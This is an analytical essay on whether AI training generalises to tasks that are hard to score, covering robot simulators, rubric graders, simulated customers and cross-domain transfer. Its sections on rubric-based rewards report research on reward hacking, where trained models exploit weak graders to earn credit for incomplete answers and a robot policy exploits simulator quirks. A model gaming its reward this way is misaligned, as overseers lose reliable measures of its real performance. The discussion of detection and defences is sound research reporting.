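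Driving needs so much data, despite its simple controls, because of those unfamiliar situations. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year would meet it about 50 times a year, which might be enough to learn from. As with the chest scans, nearly all the other data cover what the model can already handle.

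Showing that the cars are safe takes even longer. If a certain kind of serious crash happens on average once in X miles, the chance of driving N miles without one is about e^(−N/X), which falls to 5 percent when N is three times X. Suppose human drivers have such a crash once in 100 million miles. A company would then need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be 95 percent confident that its cars do better, which would take the fleet of 1,000 taxis six years. After any major change to the software, it would be unclear how many of those miles still count.

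Remote operators get around part of this problem. A taxi that can stop and request help can start earning money before it has learned to handle every rare situation, and the company learns from each request which recordings to study. Similarly, when Ambi's sorting machines drop a package, which happens a few times an hour, a person steps in.

The companies that built self-driving cars overcame a shortage of data, but doing so was expensive. Li Yi, chairman of the Chinese company 51World, compares today's excitement about robots with that about self-driving around 2016, after which nearly a hundred companies in the industry and its supply chain were forced out. For household robots, the closest equivalent to the recordings that drivers produce for free is footage from cheap cameras worn by people at work. These robots may also need less evidence of safety for much of their work, since mistakes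 in tasks such as folding towels harm nobody. But a cooking robot handles knives and hot oil in a room where children may be present, so its makers would have to collect data on rare accidents as well as recipes.

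## Simulations and graders: making practical tasks scorable

Developers can get around a shortage of data by recording people at work. They can also try to give a practical task an environment where attempts cost little and a rule for scoring them, both of which Go already has. If they can do this for little money, premise 3 fails even without more recordings.

### Practising in a simulator

A robot simulator is a program that stores the position, speed, weight and friction of every object in a scene and repeatedly calculates where each object will be a fraction of a second later. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) simulates a cheap robot arm and the room around it. The simulator updates the physics 240 times a second, and 30 times a second the model controlling the arm receives camera images and joint positions and chooses a movement.

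The program records where every object is, so it can score attempts without a human judge. If the instruction is to put a flower pot next to a bottle opener, the attempt succeeds when the two end up within two inches of each other, the arm has let go, and nothing else has moved more than an inch. The program can then put everything back and start again, which meets Karpathy's requirement that a task be resettable.

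Simulated practice is also fast. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes training a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers, with about 42 years of simulated experience. It reports that the versions that did best on the real hand had trained for only two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

### Why walking is easier than hammering

A simulation is never exactly right, so a robot usually does worse in the world than in the simulator where it trained. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) contrasts two tasks. The company Figure taught a humanoid robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to transfer. Lee quotes Brian Machado, head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, who explains that "the floor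 doesn't do anything". The floor stays still, but a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can produce a grip that works only in the simulator. Tasks that involve ropes, balloons or half-full wine glasses are even harder to transfer.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CoRMA*, measured the gap between simulation and reality on three assembly tasks. They trained a robot arm in simulation with FORGE, an existing method. The arm inserted a peg into a hole in 79 of 80 simulated attempts but only 3 of 24 real ones. Success fell from 100 to 25 percent for fitting a gear, and from 67.5 percent to zero for threading a nut. Part of the loss may come from the hardware, since FORGE was designed for a different arm.

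Wang and colleagues also trained a model to infer from force readings whether a part was moving freely, touching, sliding or jammed. With this model, the arm inserted the peg in only 60 percent of simulated attempts, but in 11 of 22 real ones. A developer who chose by simulated score would therefore have picked the method that did four times worse on the real arm.

### Varying the simulated conditions

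One remedy is to vary the simulation constantly rather than try to perfect it. In domain randomisation, the program picks new values for friction, lighting, camera position and other settings at every attempt. A model that has to succeed in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations can't depend on the quirks of any one of them, and the real world may fall within the range of variation it has learned to handle.

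*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports that a simulated hand needed about 3 years of experience to learn to rotate an object under fixed conditions, and about 100 years when the conditions varied. The computing time rose only from 1.5 to 50 hours, whereas gathering the extra 97 years of experience on a real robot would have been infeasible.

Some variations in the simulator help far more than others. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained a model on simulated demonstrations of five tasks and then made more than 10,000 attempts on real robots. Without any variation, the model succeeded in about 7 percent of real attempts on average. Varying the lighting raised this to 13 percent, and varying the height of the table raised it to 27 percent. Varying all five tested features raised it to 38 percent. Varying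 the table height probably helps so much because the model then has to work out from the image how far to reach, instead of memorising a distance.

In a separate test, reinforcement learning in the simulator also raised average real-world success from 5.6 to 33.4 percent, and to 42.8 percent when conditions varied during this training. The same model scored 70.8 percent in simulation.

The drop in success from simulation to the real world varies widely around the average. A robot that stacked bowls did almost as well outside the simulator, while one that hit a block with a hammer lost most of its success. Small design choices can matter as much as the task. In *SimRetract* (2026), a robot takes over a retractor, the tool that holds tissue aside during surgery, from a surgeon's hand. Removing a step that marks out the instrument in the camera image reduced success by 6 percentage points in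 simulation and 68 on the real robot.

| Source | Task | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Stacking two bowls | 65% | 63% |
| Jin and colleagues | Hitting a block with a hammer | 49% | 11.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inserting a peg, FORGE | 99% | 12.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inserting a peg, with force readings interpreted | 60% | 50% |
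| *SimRetract* | Grasping a retractor, instrument marked | 94% | 90% |
| *SimRetract* | Grasping a retractor, instrument not marked | 88% | 22% |

A simulator can still be useful for comparing models when its scores are too high. Hickok ran five models both in the simulator and on the real arm, none of them trained on real data from that arm. The simulator overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points but ranked all five in the right order, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The peg results show that developers can't count on a correct ranking for every task.

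*MolmoB0T* (2026) is the best evidence that simulation can replace real data. It generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations without human demonstrators. Because the simulator provides the exact position of every object, conventional planning software could calculate the movements, and a model then learned to imitate them. On real robots in unfamiliar settings, the model picked up and placed objects successfully in 79.2 percent of attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2 percent. Part of the lead came from the model's design, since an older design trained on the same simulated data reached only 46.5 percent. Door opening succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts, partly because of hardware faults.

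Premise 3 therefore looks weak for walking and for moving rigid objects. It is stronger for assembly, and probably for laundry, because cloth is hard to simulate.

### Lee's argument about office work

AI companies also build artificial workplaces to train language models, with copies of business software, programming tasks and simulated customers. Lee argues that a sim-to-real gap explains why models trained this way have changed programming and mathematics much more than law, architecture or sales. Programming languages follow exact rules, so a skill learned in a training environment works just as well outside it. The same is largely true of proofs written in Lean. But nearly all white-collar jobs involve dealing with other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts forecasts of massive disruption to other professions in 2027 or 2028.

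In τ-bench, a standard customer service benchmark, an AI agent changes flight bookings and handles shop orders for customers played by another language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people playing the same role, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

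Most of the simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give their full name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might give only a first name and mention a return. GPT-4o, one of the 31 models that played customers, was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. It also wrote short messages far less often than people did, and it rarely complained when the agent made a mistake.

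Lee is evidently right that the gap exists outside robotics. But a loss of 14 points is small next to the 86 points lost on the peg, so "almost impossible" seems too strong for short written conversations. Nobody has run a comparable test on a negotiation that lasts months, where the gap could be much larger. The agent also hadn't trained with these simulated customers, and one that had might have learned to rely on their politeness. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) provides some evidence against that worry. It describes UserRL, a system in which a mid-sized model practised with simulated users and overtook leading commercial models, and tests with real people confirmed the result.

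Robot developers would respond to the gap by varying the simulation, but it is less clear how to vary simulated customers. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human and others less, and its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A robot simulator that gets friction wrong can still detect correctly whether the simulated peg is in the hole. In an artificial office, the software can be identical to the real thing, but the score may be wrong. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. The human customers rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. More realistic customers would not correct this, because the fault is in the checker.

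### Turning a marking scheme into a reward

Developers increasingly use rubrics to score work that can't be checked exactly. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer and how much each one counts. A language model grades the answer by deciding whether it meets each criterion.

Suppose a model has to write a legal memo about whether a bakery can leave its rented shop early. A lawyer who knows the lease writes six criteria, and the grader marks two memos against them.

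| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the clause that lets the tenant leave early | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the correct last day for notice | 5 | Yes | No |
| Warns that unpaid rent would make the notice invalid | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a next step | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites no invented cases | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Is no longer than two pages | 1 | No | Yes |

The reward is r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 otherwise. Memos A and B each earn 15 of the 20 points, so each receives a reward of 0.75. If the other memos in the batch average 0.5, training makes memos like these more likely. Because a rubric ranks imperfect answers, it also meets Wei's criterion of a continuous reward.

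A weighted sum can also miss how much each error matters to the client. If the bakery's rent is fully paid, memo A's omission is harmless, while memo B's wrong date could trap the client in the lease for years. The lawyer could give the date more weight, but the right weight depends on the client's circumstances.

The grader doesn't need to be good at law, because the rubric can contain the correct date. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls this privileged information: information the grader has during training and the model does not. A grader with this information can check answers it couldn't have worked out itself.

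### Two tests of rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on medical and scientific questions. They started from a small open model, had it write 16 answers to each question and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The main baseline used the same training, but the grader simply gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they trained models on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 others.

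| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer for the grader | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were as good as the doctors' rubrics, provided the model had a reference answer to work from. Developers can therefore produce rubrics cheaply in fields that already have many good answers.

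The size of the gain is less certain, because the medical test also used a rubric and the same grader, GPT-4o-mini. A model could have scored well just by learning which kinds of answers that grader marks highly. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice and have fixed answers. There, the best rubric method beat plain marks by 7 percent in relative terms, compared with up to 31 percent on the medical questions. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but the medical figure may overstate it.

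*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) repeated this kind of training with different graders for training and testing. With a strong training grader, the model's HealthBench score rose throughout training and reached 0.316. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

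Writing scorable tasks by hand is expensive. *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, by the training-data company Pareto, states that one expert may spend 30 to 40 hours on a task. At 100 dollars an hour, 10,000 such tasks would cost about 35 million dollars, which a large AI company could easily afford for an important profession but perhaps not for every minor one. Pareto also warns that writers often make a task scorable by specifying it so tightly that it no longer requires judgement. A legal memo task that names the clause and asks only for the date is easy to mark, but finding the clause is part of the lawyer's job. Pareto sells help with this problem, so its figures warrant some caution.

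### Using consequences as the score

A rubric rewards only what its author thought of. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, then head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their actions. They list health measurements, exam results and environmental data as possible scores. If a person judges a plan before anyone tries it, the model can't earn a reward for a good idea that the judge fails to appreciate, but it can if the score depends on what happens when the plan is carried out.

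Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in separate short conversations. *Learning from experience* (2026) gives the example of a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep and keeps refining its advice. Such an agent could take steps that don't help at first, or even do some harm, if they lead to better results later.

However, their main example of success provides little evidence about practical tasks, because it comes from an environment that gives exact answers almost at once. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date the new era from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by interacting with a formal proof system.

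Sleep is much noisier. Suppose a person's sleep typically varies by an hour from night to night, and a piece of advice adds ten minutes on average. Comparing n nights with the advice to n nights without it gives an uncertainty of about 60 × √(2/n) minutes. For the ten-minute gain to be twice that uncertainty, n has to be 288, so the assistant needs 576 nights, or about 19 months, to test one piece of advice on one person.

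A company with a million users could collect a million nights of sleep data in one night, although differences between users would add some noise. Noise is therefore a smaller obstacle for a popular product than for a new one. Delay is harder to overcome, because having more users doesn't make heart disease appear sooner, and meanwhile the assistant's worse experiments affect real people. The company will be tempted to score something it can measure soon, like cholesterol when judging a diet. If it uses a wristband that counts lying still as sleep, advice to lie motionless for an hour would earn a good score even if nobody slept longer.

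### How a model exploits a score

The wristband, the rubric and the simulator all have this weakness. Each measures a substitute for the goal, and training raises the score on that substitute. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting ways the substitute differs from the goal.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as s = q + B + ε, where q is the answer's true quality, B is the grader's bias and ε is random error. Random error mostly averages out over many attempts. A bias that is the same for every answer does no harm, because training compares each score with the batch average and the constant cancels out. Training goes wrong when the bias favours some answers over others. If a grader gives longer memos higher scores, and adding paragraphs is easier than finding the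 right date, training will make the memos longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how fast this happens. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the training grader had just begun to give the model credit and asked three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whether the answers really met those criteria. They counted a credit as false only if all three rejected it.

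With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of apparent new progress on medical questions that was false rose from 39 percent to 65 percent by the end of training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent and showed no upward trend.

The weak grader's most common error was giving full credit to answers that supplied only some of the things a criterion asked for. It also accepted claims that an answer only implied, and general remarks on the right topic. In the bakery example, such a grader might give memo B its five points for writing that the tenant should give notice "in good time".

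A more accurate grader doesn't help when the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. When given the rubric, these models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

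A likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. People can fairly easily list what an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead. In the bakery rubric, only 3 of the 20 points concern what to leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting and used only models as judges, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect.

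Reward hacking may also explain part of the peg result. FORGE had learned a technique that fitted the simulator almost perfectly, and part of that technique evidently worked only there.

### Better graders, more graders and human audits

Using a better grader is the simplest defence. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut the decline in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four fifths on scientific ones, though some decline remained in both.

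Another defence is to use several graders, in the hope that an answer is less likely to fool all of them at once. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that uses a second, independent view of each answer to decide how far to trust the first grader's score. An independent judge's score was 0.32 with this method, compared with 0.27 for ordinary training, while the score used for training was slightly lower, as would be expected if the model was exploiting its grader less. But graders can share faults. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many errors as their strong one, yet the two made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions.

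Developers can also change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes finding and repairing faulty criteria before training starts. Neither method guarantees that somebody has thought of every important criterion.

Human experts are too slow to grade millions of attempts, but they can audit the grader. If lawyers check a random sample of 400 memos, they can estimate how often the grader is wrong to within about five percentage points, whether the model has written ten thousand memos or ten million. At 15 minutes per memo, the audit takes 100 hours. Repeating it during training would show when the grader's scores begin to diverge from the lawyers' opinions, so the developer would know when to stop training. The developer has to keep the audit results out of the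 training data, or the model may also learn to write memos that merely appeal to the lawyers.

Audits make the shortage of scores much easier to fix than premise 3 implies, at least for work that an expert can judge by reading it. They help less with promises like "this contract has no loopholes", which neither a lawyer nor the grader can confirm by reading the contract.

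## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

Recordings, simulators and rubrics require new work for each new kind of task. Developers could skip much of that work if practice at mathematics and programming also made a model better at law, negotiation or running a project. According to premise 4, such practice helps only a little.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer from task A to task B is the change in a model's performance at B that results from training on A. If a model practises only algebra and its geometry score rises from 40 to 52, the transfer is 12 points. Transfer is negative when training on A makes the model worse at B.

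Near transfer is between tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as algebra and geometry, while far transfer is between tasks that share little, such as algebra and negotiation. There is no sharp line between them. Tasks also differ in how well they can be checked, which matters here because premise 4 concerns tasks that lack a good checker. If a model programs better after practising algebra, that provides little evidence about premise 4, because both subjects have fast and accurate checkers.

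The premise is awkward to test because measuring transfer requires a score. Most researchers therefore use tests with an answer key, even for law or conversation. Tasks without an answer key matter most to the premise, but they are the hardest to include in an experiment.

### Why a rise in every score is weak evidence

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that scores ten points higher than its predecessor in mathematics, programming and law. Practice at mathematics might have improved its legal score. But the company may also have trained it on thousands of legal questions, and companies rarely disclose all their training data.

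*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models, whose developers had disclosed their reinforcement learning data, with the versions they started from. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on tests of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. However, the models differed in size, training method and mix of data, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of any one domain.

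A controlled experiment avoids this by training copies of the same model on one domain each and then testing every copy on all the domains.

### Practice in mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on only about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and the other two to imitate solutions written by a larger model. They then tested all three on four kinds of ordinary language use: answering questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and recognising invented facts (HaluEval).

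Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tests from 45.7 to 53.2 percent, while imitation lowered it to 21.1 percent for one copy and 29.0 for the other. The imitating copies had learned their teacher's habits as well as its mathematics. When asked to write a resignation email to a boss, one produced a long deliberation full of words like "wait" and "alternatively". Its response contained 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 in the response from the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it strengthens things the model already does, whereas imitation trains it to produce text it would not have written.

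Huan and colleagues summarise transfer as a ratio, T = ΔR(other) / ΔR(maths), where ΔR is the average relative change in score, (after − before) / before, over a group of tests. For the four language tests, T was 29 percent after reinforcement learning. This figure depends heavily on one test, CoQA, because dividing by the starting score gives great weight to tests with low starting scores. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the result, and without it T is about 5 percent.

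A model can also score low before training because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Huan and colleagues measured the original model at 10.7 percent on ACPBench, a planning test, and the trained one at 65.4. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same problems and got 54.3 percent for the same original model and 66.1 after training. The gain was 12 points instead of 55, almost entirely because the starting score was higher, so much of the first gain was probably not an improvement in planning.

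The repeat also included Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. These are the average scores from the three experiments on the four language tests, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Source and model | All four tests | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen | 45.7 → 53.2 | 57.5 → 61.6 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen | 41.0 → 51.5 | 50.7 → 50.7 |
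| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma | 64.8 → 68.8 | 69.0 → 65.5 |

Mathematics training seems to help in every case when all four tests are counted, but without CoQA the effect is positive in one case, absent in another and negative in the third. CoQA compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy response loses marks. Practice at finishing with a clear answer may therefore be enough to raise the score. Gemma also improved by less than five points on every mathematics test, so it had little new skill to carry over.

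These experiments suggest that practising mathematics has little effect, good or bad, on ordinary language tasks. But all four tests have fixed scoring rules, so they don't settle whether the same is true of tasks without a checker.

### Other subjects and other puzzles

In their own controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems. One copy practised mathematics, one programming, and one knowledge-based questions from other fields. None of them improved by a statistically significant amount outside its own domain. Mathematics training helped with programming, but the mathematics and programming copies both became worse at the tests of law, medicine and finance.

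The failure of mathematics practice is weaker support for premise 4 than it first appears, because the copy that practised knowledge questions also became worse at the knowledge tests. Medical and legal tests also depend partly on facts, which a small model may never have learned and which solving equations can't teach it. A larger model that already knows the law might benefit more from better reasoning.

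Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. The models' performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other domains, but their performance in logic, simulation and tables improved appreciably only after training on the same domain.

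All six domains can be scored automatically, so automatic scoring evidently doesn't explain why some gained more than others from training on other domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that familiarity does. The text that models first learn to predict contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science but far fewer logic grids, and practice of almost any kind may help models use what they already know. Difficulty also mattered, since easy programming tests benefited more from training on other domains than hard ones did.

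In a later comparison in the same work, skill at mathematics did not give two specialist models a usable skill at logic puzzles. The models, which have 7 billion parameters and were trained by other groups mainly on mathematics, solved more than 80 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. They scored 1 percent or less on Zebra Puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size trained on all six domains scored 39 percent on the puzzles. The puzzle test gives partial credit, so scores near zero may also reflect answers in the wrong form.

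More recent experiments also find uneven transfer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested models in domains other than the one they were trained in, and reports improvement over the starting model in nine of twelve combinations. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on, and writing database queries benefited least from training in other domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training in other domains interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. These results make it hard to predict, from the two subjects alone, even whether training in one will help or harm performance in the other.

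### What practice strengthens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that the direction varies because reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each of its strategies, such as working through cases or setting up an equation. To check this, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about 13 percent of its answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 answers collected before training, so training may also have made some very rare strategies common.

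They then describe transfer with a formula. For a single training problem x and a new task y, it is

p′(z | y) ∝ p(z | y) × [p′(z | x) / p(z | x)]^c,

where z is a strategy, p and p′ are its probabilities before and after training, and c measures how similar the two tasks are to the model. A strategy that became more common on the training problem also becomes more common on the new task, and more so if the tasks look alike.

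Suppose a customer writes to a shop with a vague complaint. The original model answers at once half the time and asks a question first the other half. Practice at mathematics, where nobody is available to answer questions, triples the model's odds of answering at once on mathematics problems. If c is 0, the model treats the customer as before. If c is 0.5, it answers the customer at once 63 percent of the time, and if c is 1, 75 percent. Whether this transfer is good depends on the complaint. If the complaint was too vague to answer, the transfer has made the model worse at serving the customer.

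*Gym-V* (2026) reports that training a model on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, lowered its score at the number puzzle 2048. The training had taught the model a default strategy that works in FrozenLake but is wrong for 2048.

The formula comes from a simplified model of training that leaves out much of what happens in a large network, but it gives a plausible reason to expect some far transfer. Checking each step and noticing contradictions are useful in both proofs and contracts, though a model can't learn from these habits what the other side in a negotiation wants.

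### A test without an answer key

The most relevant experiment for premise 4 is in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 mathematics problems with an exact checker, and another copy on 5,000 conversational requests. The conversational requests have no answer key, so a reward model trained on human preferences to predict which answers people like scored each response. The training procedure was otherwise the same.

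Yin and colleagues tested both copies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which contain open-ended requests. Another language model compares each response with a reference model's response and chooses the better one. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for response length on AlpacaEval 2. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained on 230,000 questions from many subjects, with reference answers.

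| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| General-Reasoner, 230,000 questions | 30.3 | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| 5,000 conversational requests | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Mathematics practice carried over substantially to AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, producing 45 and 71 percent of the gains from direct practice. With a model twice as large, the shares were 43 and 59 percent. Imitating 5,000 worked solutions left both scores almost unchanged, so exposure to mathematics alone did not produce the gains.

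But more training on checkable tasks did not close the gap. General-Reasoner was trained on 46 times as many questions, from a much wider range of subjects, and did no better at conversation than the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. By contrast, training directly on conversational requests raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35 percent with 1,000 requests to 61 percent with 5,000, although the larger set also meant more training steps.

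The exact percentages depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics copy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 8.9 percent and the conversation copy's to 21.9 percent, but the order stayed the same. They did not use the new judge on the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain from mathematics would remain under it. The tests also consist of single responses to written requests, which is very different from negotiating a lease or managing a team.

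### Learning a skill or bringing one out

The last column of the table makes it less clear that mathematical skill carried over. Practice at conversation improved the mathematics score almost as much as practice at mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. *MARO* (2026) similarly reports that training models in simulated social interaction improved their mathematics and their ability to follow instructions.

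Either kind of practice probably made the model more careful in using the mathematics and conversation it had already learned from text but used unreliably. Chatting is unlikely to have taught it algebra. The familiarity pattern that Cheng, Hao and colleagues found fits this explanation, since the domains that benefited from any kind of practice were the ones most common in models' training text.

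If so, these experiments may overstate what a company would gain by adding more mathematics practice to a finished chatbot. Most of the experiments start from models that had only learned to predict text, so the first few thousand problems bring out a lot of unused ability. A commercial chatbot has already had that benefit. But a larger model has also learned much more from text, so practice may have more to bring out. Experiments with small models can't show which effect is bigger.

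The ability to learn from criticism is a transferable skill that would matter more for practical work than mathematics itself. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on conversations in which a teacher comments on its attempts at mathematics problems. The model then improved by 12.5 percent at navigating mazes and by 19 percent at a puzzle about sorting words into groups, with no teacher present. It also scored 18.7 percent on a test of editing code, compared with 12.2 percent for a model trained on single attempts. These tasks all have clear results, but a model that had learned to use criticism could also learn a job from a colleague's comments, and the supply of scored examples for that job would matter less.

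### The common factor in benchmark scores

Comparisons of finished models provide another argument for transfer, because a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too. Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

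An index of this kind typically assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which equals 50 percent when ability matches difficulty. Statisticians call a quantity like C a common factor. If C predicts scores well, researchers can test a model on a few benchmarks and estimate its scores on the rest.

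The common factor doesn't show why the scores move together. Suppose three companies spend 2, 4 and 6 million dollars on training and split the money equally between mathematics and law. Each million spent on a subject raises the score in that subject by five points and has no effect on the other. The companies' models gain 5, 10 and 15 points in both subjects, so the two scores are perfectly correlated without any transfer, and the common factor is the size of the budget. Real models also differ in size and in how much text they were trained on, and both affect almost every score.

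Two models can also have similar index scores but different strengths. GPT-4.5, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers, scores 137.6. The small reasoning model o1-mini scores 136.6, and the difference is well within the margin of error. If reinforcement learning on checkable problems improves mainly checkable skills, o1-mini should do relatively better at mathematics and GPT-4.5 at essays. Comparing many such pairs would be more informative about transfer than the index scores, which don't show this difference.

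The index has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Strong transfer would produce this faster rise, but so could training that helped only with checkable skills, because popular benchmarks mostly test those.

The correlation is evidence against the idea that abilities develop independently. A prediction in 2023 that models getting better at mathematics would also get better at programming and at answering science questions would have been right, whatever the cause. The prediction should keep working while companies train on many domains at once, but it is less reliable for work they neither train on nor measure.

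### The dispute between Ord and Anthropic

In June 2026, a claim by Anthropic led to a dispute over whether abilities that are hard to check improve along with the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which considers whether AI systems may soon develop their own successors, calls a stall in progress unlikely because every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success at open-ended tasks. Toby Ord disputed this, and expects less transfer to tasks that are hard to check and a lower plateau in performance on them.

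Anthropic's main evidence comes from its own engineers' work with Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and the one from the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. This measure comes closer to judgement than the success rate does, and it rose much more slowly.

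It also favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the company chose moments when the person had gone wrong. In 127 other cases where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

An open-ended task can also be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The fix was easy to check because a job either crashes or runs. The figures also rely on a Claude model's judgement of whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. They are good evidence of rapid progress at programming and research within one company, but much weaker evidence about negotiation or law.

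They are not evidence of transfer either, because Claude could have improved at these tasks through direct practice. Programming is one of the domains AI companies train on most heavily. Anthropic's view of the curve and Ord's view of transfer could both be true.

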